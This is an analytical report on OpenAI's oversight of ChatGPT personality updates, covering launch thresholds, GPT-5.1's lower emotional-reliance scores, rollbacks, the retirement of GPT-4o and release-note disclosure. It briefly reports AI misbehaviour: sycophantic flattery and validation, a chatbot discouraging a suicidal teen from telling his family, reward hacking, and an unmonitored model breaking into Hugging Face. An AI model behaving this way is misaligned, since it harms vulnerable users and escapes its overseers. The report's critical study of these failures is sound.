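OpenAI already had a much more exact procedure for catastrophic risks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated nine days before the HH rollout began, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

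OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

Before a release, staff run automated tests with preset warning levels and compile the results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also reviews the safeguards and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

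| | Preparedness Framework | Behavior commitment of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High and Critical, defined in writing | None published |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Not stated |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership | Not stated |
| Who oversees the decision | A committee of the board | Not stated |
| What OpenAI promises to publish | Test results and reasons for the decision, for major launches | Known limitations of the updates it announces |

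The framework also allows the advisory group to look beyond the test scores and OpenAI's leadership to overrule the group. But an employee who disagrees can point to a written threshold and ask why the company isn't applying it. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

These thresholds had a visible effect in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning for upcoming releases and put its largest training run on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and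 set out the stronger safeguards the model needed for release.

Written thresholds don't prevent every failure. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then said it was rewriting the framework. Who does this work is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denied.

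### Why personality falls outside the framework

A change of tone is very unlikely to trigger this procedure. OpenAI reserves it for severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be plausible, measurable and new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Emotional reliance can take weeks to develop, and OpenAI can withdraw a model that encourages it. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the April 2025 revision because it didn't meet these criteria.

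This makes sense because the framework is meant for catastrophes. But it means there is no written threshold for a small harm to each of very many people, however large the total harm.

OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets rules such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to flattery, but it usually means steering people toward something, and a model can flatter them without doing that. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

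### GPT-5.1 Instant, the warmer default

The release of GPT-5.1 Instant, which began on November 12, 2025, tested OpenAI's promise. The launch announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), describes the model as "warmer by default and more conversational". When asked for help with stress, the older GPT-5 goes straight to a list of exercises, while GPT-5.1 Instant starts with "I've got you, Ron" before offering a similar list.

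The announcement also includes an example from GPT-5.1 Thinking, a reasoning model that OpenAI released at the same time, also with a warmer tone. A user has spilled coffee before a meeting and asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 replies that they probably didn't, because people overestimate how much others notice. GPT-5.1 Thinking adds that such moments "actually make you more likable" and that any colleagues who noticed probably respected the user for carrying on. The reply is kind, but the model had no information about what the colleagues thought, and the example shows how easily a warmer tone can lead to telling people what they want to hear.

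OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with two earlier versions of GPT-5 Instant on its offline tests, which use deliberately difficult conversations.

| Test (higher is better) | August 15 version | October 3 version | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |

The drops look bigger as failure rates. GPT-5.1 Instant broke the emotional reliance policy in 5.5% of cases, nearly four times the October version's 1.4%. Its failure rate on mental health was 11.7%, about double the October version's 5.6%. The August version had failed 31.2% of the emotional reliance cases and 74.9% of the mental health cases.

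OpenAI called both drops slight. It didn't publish the number of test conversations, so chance could explain part of each drop. But a standard calculation that treats the two models' results as independent suggests about 160 conversations per test would be enough to make either drop statistically significant.

OpenAI also measured live conversations during its A/B tests. The new model's replies looked worse on emotional reliance than the October version's, though still better than the August version's. They looked slightly better than the October version's on mental health and about the same on self-harm. OpenAI had low statistical confidence in the comparisons with the October version because bad replies are very rare and the A/B tests were fairly small. Still, the offline and live results differed only on mental health, and both suggested that the new model was worse than the October version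 on emotional reliance.

GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the October version in seven of the 13 categories of difficult conversations, including harassment, hate and both self-harm categories. It scored 0.976 for resisting jailbreaks, up from 0.850.

OpenAI launched the model and published all these figures the same day in the system card addendum. It promised to keep investigating mental health and emotional reliance after the launch. If further measurements showed a problem, it could, for example, send sensitive conversations to a safer model. The launch announcement directed readers to the addendum but didn't mention the lower scores.

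### "Code Orange"

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to make ChatGPT warmer that autumn. Khaleej Times reported that some users who found GPT-5 cold felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October, Altman wrote that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

Turley sent his "Code Orange" message to all employees the same month. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen". The linked memo set a target of 5% more daily users, and GPT-5.1 came out seven weeks before the deadline.

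The timing doesn't prove that the target caused the launch. Building a model takes time, so OpenAI had probably started on GPT-5.1 before Turley wrote the message. Users had also asked for a chatbot that was more enjoyable to talk to, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement.

But the message shows how awkward it would have been to hold the model back. Turley had just told the whole company that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and the new model was warmer. Anyone who wanted to delay it over a drop of 0.041 on an offline test would have been arguing against the remedy for a problem he had declared urgent.

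On launch day, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, said the company had to be "vigilant" about the risk of people becoming attached to its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer*.

### Did the rule work?

There is a reasonable case for the launch. GPT-5.1 Instant was far safer on these tests than the August version, which had been the default until early October. It lost about 14% of the gain made between August and October on the emotional reliance tests, and about 9% of the gain on the mental health tests. Almost any new model will do worse than its predecessor on something, so a company that blocked every model with a decline would rarely release anything, including models that improve safety in other areas. Outsiders can debate the problem only because OpenAI disclosed it.

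The problem doesn't seem to have lasted, either. On the simulated-user tests OpenAI published in May 2026, the next model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored higher than GPT-5.1 Instant on both subjects.

The comparison with August is generous, though. ChatGPT's users had the October version when GPT-5.1 arrived, and GPT-5.1 scored worse than that version on both tests. If a model only has to beat the August version, OpenAI could launch seven models in a row that each score 0.041 lower on emotional reliance than the one before, and the last would still pass with a score of 0.699.

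OpenAI also had particular reason to worry about this decline, because it was making ChatGPT warmer and emotional reliance is one of the main dangers of a warm chatbot. It had a proxy measurement showing the decline, as its May promise required, and a hint of the same problem in live conversations. It had no obvious safety reason to hurry, but it chose to investigate after the launch.

OpenAI could have kept the default personality less warm and let users choose a warmer one, which would have been less drastic than blocking the model. On the same day, it released an updated set of optional personalities, including Friendly, which it described as "warm and chatty". Fewer people would have been exposed to the warmth, though those most likely to become attached might also have been the most likely to choose it.

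The launch was probably a tolerable risk for most users, but it is less reassuring as a test of OpenAI's promise. The company could consider the lower scores, approve the model and still claim to have kept that promise, because it had never said what result would block a launch. It did much the same in August 2026, when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol despite the drop in the model's self-harm score.

### What a written threshold could look like

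A numerical rule for blocking launches would be hard to get right. If OpenAI had blocked any model that scored more than 0.02 below its predecessor on emotional reliance, it would have stopped GPT-5.1 Instant, but also GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose drops of 0.032 and 0.028 may have been noise.

If OpenAI counted only statistically significant drops, it would miss real declines when a test was small. A company could then make it easier to launch by testing less.

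A more flexible rule would pause the launch after a clear decline until a named executive published the reasons for going ahead. OpenAI has described something similar for other risks. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported that the company defines a "safety claim" as a specific statement about a model, including its conditions and limits, that evidence can test. A safety case combines several such claims and must also state the remaining risk.

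For a personality update, one claim might be that the new model is no more likely than the current one to encourage emotional reliance in difficult conversations. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.1 Instant wouldn't have supported that claim. OpenAI would have had to defend a weaker one, such as that the decline in performance was small and justified by the other improvements.

### Courts and state governments

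By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, according to Khaleej Times. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked with ChatGPT about suicide before he took his life in April 2025. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

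That admission matters for launch decisions because a model can pass a test of single replies and still fail after hundreds of messages. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which might show who approved a model and what the testers had told them. But lawsuits usually begin after someone has been hurt. Their expense can make OpenAI more cautious about its next launch without helping it recognize a bad candidate model.

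In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on both sycophancy and user retention, which could show them how the company balanced the two. OpenAI doesn't need their approval to change ChatGPT's tone.

### The embedded assessors

In September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

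The assignments for Apollo, METR and Goodfire don't include ChatGPT's personality. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments would focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". Apollo is checking whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training.

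*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes a six-week review, starting in early December 2026, of some of the tests that OpenAI runs on its models after post-training. Transluce wants to know how well these tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the designers intended. Deception is on OpenAI's May 2025 list of concerns that can block a launch. A model that learns to score well with a sycophancy grader without becoming more honest would be reward hacking.

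Transluce could therefore examine a sycophancy test only if OpenAI includes one in the selection or agrees to a request for one. Transluce has said it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The published terms give Transluce no power to stop a launch. It also couldn't publicly warn people about a bad personality update before launch, because it isn't allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and an unreleased candidate is presumably one of those. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees decisions under the Preparedness Framework.

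In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's Slack. The Model Behavior team discussed HH's sycophancy in a Slack channel in April 2025. Under the 2026 rules, an assessor would have learned of that discussion only if someone had mentioned it.

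Publishing it would also have been difficult. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but he wrote that the program didn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

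## Rollout, monitoring and reversal

Once OpenAI has approved a personality update, how quickly it can undo the change depends partly on how it ships it.

### Shipping a change and taking it back

OpenAI usually releases a retrained or new model gradually. GPT-5.1 went to paying users first, then to free and logged-out users. Enterprise and Edu customers could switch it on up to a week before it became their only default. OpenAI spread the rollout over a few days to keep performance stable.

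A slow rollout can also limit the harm from a bad personality, but only if staff find the fault before everyone has the model. In April 2025, OpenAI gave HH to all its users in about two days, then took two more to conclude that something was wrong. If it had paused at 5% of users over that weekend, the other 95% would have been spared. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so 5% was still 25 million people, surely enough to produce the same embarrassing screenshots. But staff would have had to take those complaints seriously even though users in the A/B test had rated HH well.

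To undo a retraining, OpenAI has to move its traffic back to the older version, which took about 24 hours in April 2025. A system prompt edit is quicker to make and undo because OpenAI only has to change some text. But OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that system prompts, "while easy to modify, have a more limited impact" than post-training. The company also adjusted the prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in use after the rollback, so the calmer ChatGPT of May 2025 resulted from both an older model and new instructions.

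Replacing the default model can change ChatGPT's manner the most, but OpenAI can keep the old model available so that users who dislike the change can switch back without OpenAI reversing it for everyone. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 without giving most users that option.

### GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in users and began removing eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. When people reopened old GPT-4o conversations, GPT-5 answered instead. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. The older models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5, although developers could still use them through OpenAI's API.

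OpenAI designed GPT-5 to choose automatically between a fast model and a reasoning model so that people wouldn't face a confusing menu of model names. The switching system, or router, broke for part of the first day, and Altman admitted in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) identifies the router as central to the protests.

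Many users also missed GPT-4o's manner, which fixing the router couldn't restore. Willison quoted one who relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and said GPT-5 felt different enough to affect their work.

OpenAI responded to both complaints. The day after the launch, Altman said the router would work better and that Plus subscribers could have GPT-4o back. By August 12, GPT-4o was in the model menu for all paying users by default. OpenAI was probably able to restore it so quickly because it was still running the model for developers. Free users had no way to return to an older model, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025).

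*ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025) reported that Nick Turley called the removal of GPT-4o "a miss" and was surprised by the "level of attachment" people felt to the model. OpenAI would no longer remove old models without warning, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if it ever retired GPT-4o.

A researcher later analyzed 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, the campaign to save the model. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, users grieved for the model much as people grieve for a dead friend. Another Decoder article, apparently about the same analysis, reported that only around 27% of the posts showed clear emotional attachment, even though they came from people who cared enough to join a campaign. Some of the other users may simply have lost a tool that suited their work.

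After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model more often but removed old models more slowly. GPT-4o had been the default for about a year, whereas OpenAI replaced the default six times in the 14 months after GPT-5's release. These faster changes contradict the prediction in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* that ChatGPT's size would push OpenAI toward slower, more considered changes.

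### The "warmer and friendlier" GPT-5

Bringing back GPT-4o didn't help people who used GPT-5 and found it cold. On August 15, eight days after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". The new version would add small acknowledgments such as "Good question" or "Great start", and would take up to a day to reach everyone. OpenAI didn't say whether it had retrained the model or edited its instructions.

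A participant in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, objected to the change, complaining that "Great question!" was appearing in replies where it hadn't before.

OpenAI told users that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality. It said these were the tests it had described in the GPT-5 system card, but it gave no new score. It also defined sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". This definition is narrower than the problem OpenAI had described in its May post-mortem, where it said the April update also validated doubts and urged impulsive actions.

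The assurance may have been accurate but left out the greater risk, which was emotional reliance. When OpenAI later tested the August 15 version for that risk, the model's responses broke the company's policy in about half of the difficult cases. OpenAI didn't publish a score for the cooler version that came before, so it's unclear whether the extra warmth was the cause.

OpenAI had now changed course twice in four months because of user complaints, first in April about too much flattery and then in August about too little warmth. Complaints are good evidence of what people dislike, but they can't show whether a friendlier model is good for the people who enjoy it.

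### How long old models stay

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, by contrast, it kept GPT-5 available to paying subscribers for three months so they could compare the two and adapt at their own pace. By June 2026, its general rule was to keep models in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor came out.

The notice it gave still varied a good deal.

| Model | Announcement of removal | Removal from ChatGPT | Notice |
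|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking | November 12, 2025 | February 13, 2026 | 93 days |
| GPT-4o, final removal | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5.2 | March 3, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | 101 days |
| GPT-4.5 | May 28, 2026 | June 26, 2026 | 29 days |
| o3 | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |

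GPT-4o had the shortest notice after August 2025, even though its loss had caused the protests and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" for it. In OpenAI's defense, paying users had been able to keep it for six months after GPT-5 arrived, and they knew the company was watching how many people used it. But someone who relied on GPT-4o every day had only 15 days to prepare once the date was public.

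The transition periods mainly help paying customers. Enterprise and Edu workspaces can also turn on some older models for a limited time, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Most people use ChatGPT for free and get the new default.

Smaller updates don't come with the same protection. When OpenAI retunes a model without renaming it, the new version replaces the old one. For example, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant twice in early 2026, and neither announcement offered a way to keep the earlier version. Users who disliked the new tone could only adjust the personality settings or choose a different model.

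### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work and preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. It gave several reasons for now retiring the model: those subscribers' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, users could adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm themselves, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on the models most people used.

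The 0.1% figure makes the remaining group look smaller than it was. ContentGrip's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o amid backlash over AI emotional dependency* estimated it at 800,000 people. This is a rough guess, since OpenAI didn't publish its number of daily users with the percentage. OpenAI also didn't say whether the 0.1% was a share of all users or only of those who could select GPT-4o. If it was a share of all users, and one in 20 of them paid, about 2% of paying users were still choosing GPT-4o every day.

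OpenAI's announcement didn't mention any harm linked to GPT-4o. By then the company faced several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned the model, as Small (2026) reported. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had also compiled roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions. Most involved GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. That count doesn't prove that GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models, because it had been the default long enough to appear in many cases anyway. But the lawsuits gave OpenAI another reason to retire the model, whether or not they influenced the decision.

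More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model. One woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. Around this time, Altman said relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more" (Fortune, 2026), though he didn't directly mention the retirement.

This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It removed GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, and moved users' existing conversations to newer models. Until April 3, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could still use it in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers kept access through the API.

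OpenAI handled its older voice modes similarly. It planned to retire Standard Voice in September 2025, then kept it because it was "special to some folks". In November 2026 it announced that it would retire both Standard and Advanced Voice on December 11. By then almost all ChatGPT voice users had moved to a newer model, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes.

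### Monitoring after launch

In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update in response to its own monitoring rather than a public outcry. The update was a new version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, meant to improve the length of its answers. On June 6, less than a week after releasing it, OpenAI announced that it was rolling the version back because "our automated monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags".

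OpenAI didn't define "content flag", but it is presumably a mark that an automated classifier puts on a message that may break the company's rules. A simple monitoring system would count these flags and alert staff when there are more than usual. Suppose a model writes a million replies an hour and the classifier normally flags one in 1,000. Staff would expect about 1,000 flags an hour, and if the replies are independent, chance would rarely move that number by more than about 60. A rise to 1,200 would stand out within an hour, though a real system would also have to allow for the time of day and big news events.

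Flags can increase without a model becoming less safe. For example, if the new version of o4-mini wrote longer answers, the classifier had more text in which to find something wrong. OpenAI was cautious in withdrawing the model on such an uncertain signal. It didn't publish the size or cause of the increase.

The automated alert wasn't clearly faster than the public was in April, when OpenAI began its rollback four days after it started releasing HH. But an automated alert can catch faults nobody complains about. For example, a person who gets forbidden content out of a model has little reason to report it.

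Counting content flags might not have caught HH, because an alarm can only detect what its classifier measures. OpenAI could build a similar alarm for sycophancy by grading random samples of replies, as it did in GPT-5's early A/B tests. If it graded 10,000 replies a day and 5% were usually sycophantic, a rise to 7% would increase the daily count from about 500 to about 700, which would be obvious the same day. OpenAI has continued to measure some behavior in live conversations, but no public account appears to describe a continuous sycophancy alarm or the increase that would trigger one.

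OpenAI can also protect some users without withdrawing a model. In 2025 it used GPT-5's router to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. After the October 3 update, it sent many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which handled them just as well and answered faster. In September 2026 it ended most automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro users but kept it "for safety purposes". Such switching is a useful backup for conversations that a classifier recognizes as dangerous, but it does little about mild flattery, which can appear in any conversation.

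Even a simple mistake can last for weeks. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings and unintentionally reduced it at a third, Extended, which people choose for more careful reasoning. OpenAI restored that setting 25 days later, on February 4. The mistake affected effort rather than personality, but a wrong setting is much easier to check than a tone that has become slightly too agreeable.

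### Corrections instead of reversals in 2026

OpenAI's Model Release Notes list no withdrawal of a personality update between January and late August 2026. When OpenAI wanted a different tone, it released another update.

On January 22, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and 19 days later it made the model more measured. It released GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, with fewer unnecessary caveats and less of the overly declarative phrasing that had interrupted conversations. Thirteen days later, it reduced that model's use of teaser phrases. GPT-5.5 Instant became the default on May 5, and on May 28 OpenAI updated it to give fewer overlong or bullet-heavy answers. On June 24, OpenAI made the model's formatting less templated and improved how it responded when users pushed back.

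The February change looks like a partial reversal of January's, although OpenAI didn't describe it as one. The other changes fixed particular habits and kept the rest of the model. That approach makes sense for a minor annoyance, because going back to an older model would also lose the newer one's improvements.

Releasing a new version would be too slow a way to correct a serious fault. These corrections came about two to four weeks after the version they adjusted, while the April rollback took about a day once OpenAI had decided on it. Each new version can also introduce new problems. The notes don't show whether OpenAI considered a rollback in any of these cases, or whether any of the faults was serious enough to need one.

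### One tone for quick and slow answers

Until August 2026, switching from a quick answer to a more carefully reasoned one could change ChatGPT's manner as well as its thoroughness, as in Laurentia Romaniuk's example of the cancer diagnosis.

On August 6, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for both kinds of answer. A slider let them choose how long the model thinks. OpenAI said choosing more effort should feel like giving the model extra time for a fuller answer, not like switching to another model "with its own tone or style". Free and Go users received GPT-5.6 Luna later that week.

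The change makes ChatGPT more predictable, but a fault in Sol's personality can now affect both quick and slow answers. Users who dislike its tone can't avoid it by asking for more reasoning. OpenAI limited the risk by not changing the versions of Sol in Work and Codex, its office and coding tools.

OpenAI released GPT-6 more gradually. It put GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna into Work and Codex on September 22, about two weeks before it brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats. Professional tasks are a limited test of personality because people are less likely to bring up personal problems, such as a breakup, during them. OpenAI also described the Work and Codex models as separate from those in Chat, so it may have learned little from the earlier release about how GPT-6 would behave in conversation.

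OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Sol in paying users' chats on October 7 and GPT-6 Luna in Free and Go users' chats the next day. Besides changing the wording of answers, the update let ChatGPT respond with diagrams, calculators or games, and start answering before it had finished thinking. If OpenAI follows its 90-day rule, paying users will be able to keep GPT-5.6 until about January 5, 2027, though the company didn't mention a transition period when it announced the update.

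## Release notes and announcements

When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to everyday chats in October 2026, the release note described diagrams, calculators and faster answers, but not how the new default model would sound. OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to tell users more than this.

In its post-mortem on the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to "proactively communicate" about updates to the models in ChatGPT, whether "subtle" or not. It also promised to explain known limitations when announcing incremental updates, as it already did for major launches, "so users can understand the good and the bad".

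Near the end of the same post, OpenAI used more cautious wording for its promise to announce updates. It said it would "try to communicate even subtle changes" if they could make a real difference to people's conversations with ChatGPT. Under that wording, OpenAI only has to try, and it decides which changes matter enough to announce.

### Before the promises

OpenAI began its note on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with "Bug fixes and performance improvements", a stock phrase from app updates. It said that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version. It also said it would have liked to explain exactly how the responses differed, but couldn't because measuring and describing such changes in detail was "an ongoing area of research in itself". That November, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, in one sentence that listed which users had the update but didn't describe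 what had changed.

The January 2025 note on GPT-4o was more specific. OpenAI listed increased emoji use under its own heading and added that the model might use even more emoji with people who used them themselves. Users could learn from the note that the increase was deliberate.

OpenAI's note on the April 2025 update is dated April 25, a day after the rollout began. It first lists better timing for saving memories and stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, then "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The Model Behavior team had complained that HH was too eager to keep a conversation going, and "more proactive" may be a kinder description of the same habit. OpenAI didn't mention that it had started using thumbs ratings as an additional reward signal.

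A week later, OpenAI admitted its release notes hadn't contained enough information. It also said it hadn't proactively announced the update because it had expected the change to be fairly subtle. But Altman had posted on X that the update "improved both intelligence and personality", which most people would call an announcement. OpenAI presumably meant that it had made no official announcement beyond the release note. By that standard, an executive's post on X isn't enough to keep the promise.

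In any case, Altman's post wouldn't have helped users much. They learned that ChatGPT's personality was better, but not in what way.

### Fourteen updates in 15 months

OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes listed 14 changes to ChatGPT's default model or its manner between GPT-5's launch in August 2025 and the end of October 2026. The table shows what users could learn from those notes without opening the blog posts and system cards that accompanied some of them.

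| Date | Model | What OpenAI said had changed | Method named | Test results | Known limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | One system that switches between models; tone not mentioned | New model | None | None |
| August 15, 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer, with phrases such as "Good question" | No | No increase in sycophancy; no score | None specific; calls warmth without sycophancy a research challenge |
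| October 3, 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better support for people in distress | Training | As good as GPT-5 Thinking on such questions; no score | None |
| November 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Smarter and more conversational | New models | None | None |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Clearer structure; Instant keeps its warm tone | New models | Early testers' impressions | None |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational; better at adapting its tone | System prompt | None | None |
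| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured; important information first | No | None | None |
| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dead ends | New model | None | None |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teaser phrases | No | None | None |
| May 5, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More direct; fewer follow-up questions and emoji | New model | None | None |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural; fewer long or bullet-heavy answers | No | None | None on behavior |
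| June 24, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Adapts better when users push back; less templated | No | None | None |
| August 6, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | More reliable facts and more focused answers from Sol | New default (Luna); no (Sol) | None | None on behavior |
| October 7, 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Visuals and interactive tools; tone not mentioned | New models | None | None on behavior |

OpenAI now announces much smaller changes than it used to. In 2024 it might have listed a reduction in teaser phrases under "bug fixes", but in March 2026 it gave the change its own entry and quoted three of the phrases. It even announced two new fallback models, which people get only after they use up their allowance of the main one. It said one would feel more natural in conversation and the other would have a better-judged tone.

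The notes contain much less about how OpenAI made each change. Eight of the 14 updates changed a model that people were already using, and OpenAI named the method for only two of those eight, in October 2025 and January 2026. The method matters because retraining can unintentionally change other behavior and is harder to undo than a system prompt edit.

None of the 14 notes includes a test score. For the August 15 and October 3 updates, OpenAI summarized an internal comparison in words. For GPT-5.2, it reported early testers' impressions and directed readers to a blog post for the evaluations.

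Some descriptions also leave out an obvious risk. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that when users "push back on an answer", GPT-5.5 Instant should adapt instead of repeating its original approach. That is an improvement if the user is right or has explained the request better, but a model that adapts too readily when the user is wrong is being sycophantic. OpenAI may have tested whether the model distinguishes these cases, but it didn't mention such a test in the note.

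Readers of the release notes also learned late that GPT-5.1 Instant was warmer. OpenAI called the new default "warmer" in the launch announcement, but in the November 2025 note it described the model's answers as "more conversational" and didn't use the word "warmer". In December, it wrote in the notes that GPT-5.2 Instant was keeping "the warmer, more conversational tone introduced in GPT-5.1 Instant".

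OpenAI has changed the chat model again since October. Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) reported on November 24 that the company had released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for everyday conversation in ChatGPT's Chat tab.

### Changes that OpenAI disclosed late

About a month after promising to announce updates, OpenAI broke that promise by releasing a version of o4-mini without publishing a note. The version was meant to improve the length of responses, which is part of a chatbot's manner. OpenAI disclosed the change only when it rolled the version back on June 6, 2025.

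Similarly, OpenAI didn't disclose its January 2026 cuts to GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time until February 4, when it restored the Extended setting. It had reduced that setting's thinking time by accident, which may explain why it didn't disclose that cut sooner, but it made the other cuts deliberately because it had observed that people preferred faster answers.

OpenAI could argue that adjusting thinking time is a settings change rather than a model update, but that would be harder to argue about the new version of o4-mini.

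Both changes became public when OpenAI had something to correct. An unannounced change that causes no trouble may never appear in the release notes, so outsiders can't work out what share of its updates OpenAI discloses. OpenAI did write in February 2026 that it "periodically" adjusts default thinking times based on ongoing experiments.

People in an A/B test would probably rate a model differently if they knew it was new, which is a good reason not to tell them about the test. That reason no longer applies once OpenAI releases the change to everyone.

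### Limitations of voices, but not of personalities

In June 2025, OpenAI seemed to be keeping its promise to explain known limitations. It published three notes within a week that each listed them.

In its note on Advanced Voice, OpenAI warned paying users about unexpected variations in tone and pitch, which were more noticeable with some voices. It also said the voice mode still occasionally produced sounds resembling ads, gibberish or background music. For o3-pro, a slow reasoning model, OpenAI listed three missing functions, including image generation. When it upgraded ChatGPT's search, it told users responses might be longer and that the model's reasoning sometimes appeared unexpectedly after simple questions.

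The following month, OpenAI introduced study mode, which asks students questions instead of just giving them answers. OpenAI said the mode ran on custom system instructions and could therefore behave inconsistently. It planned to train the behavior into its main models once it had learned what worked.

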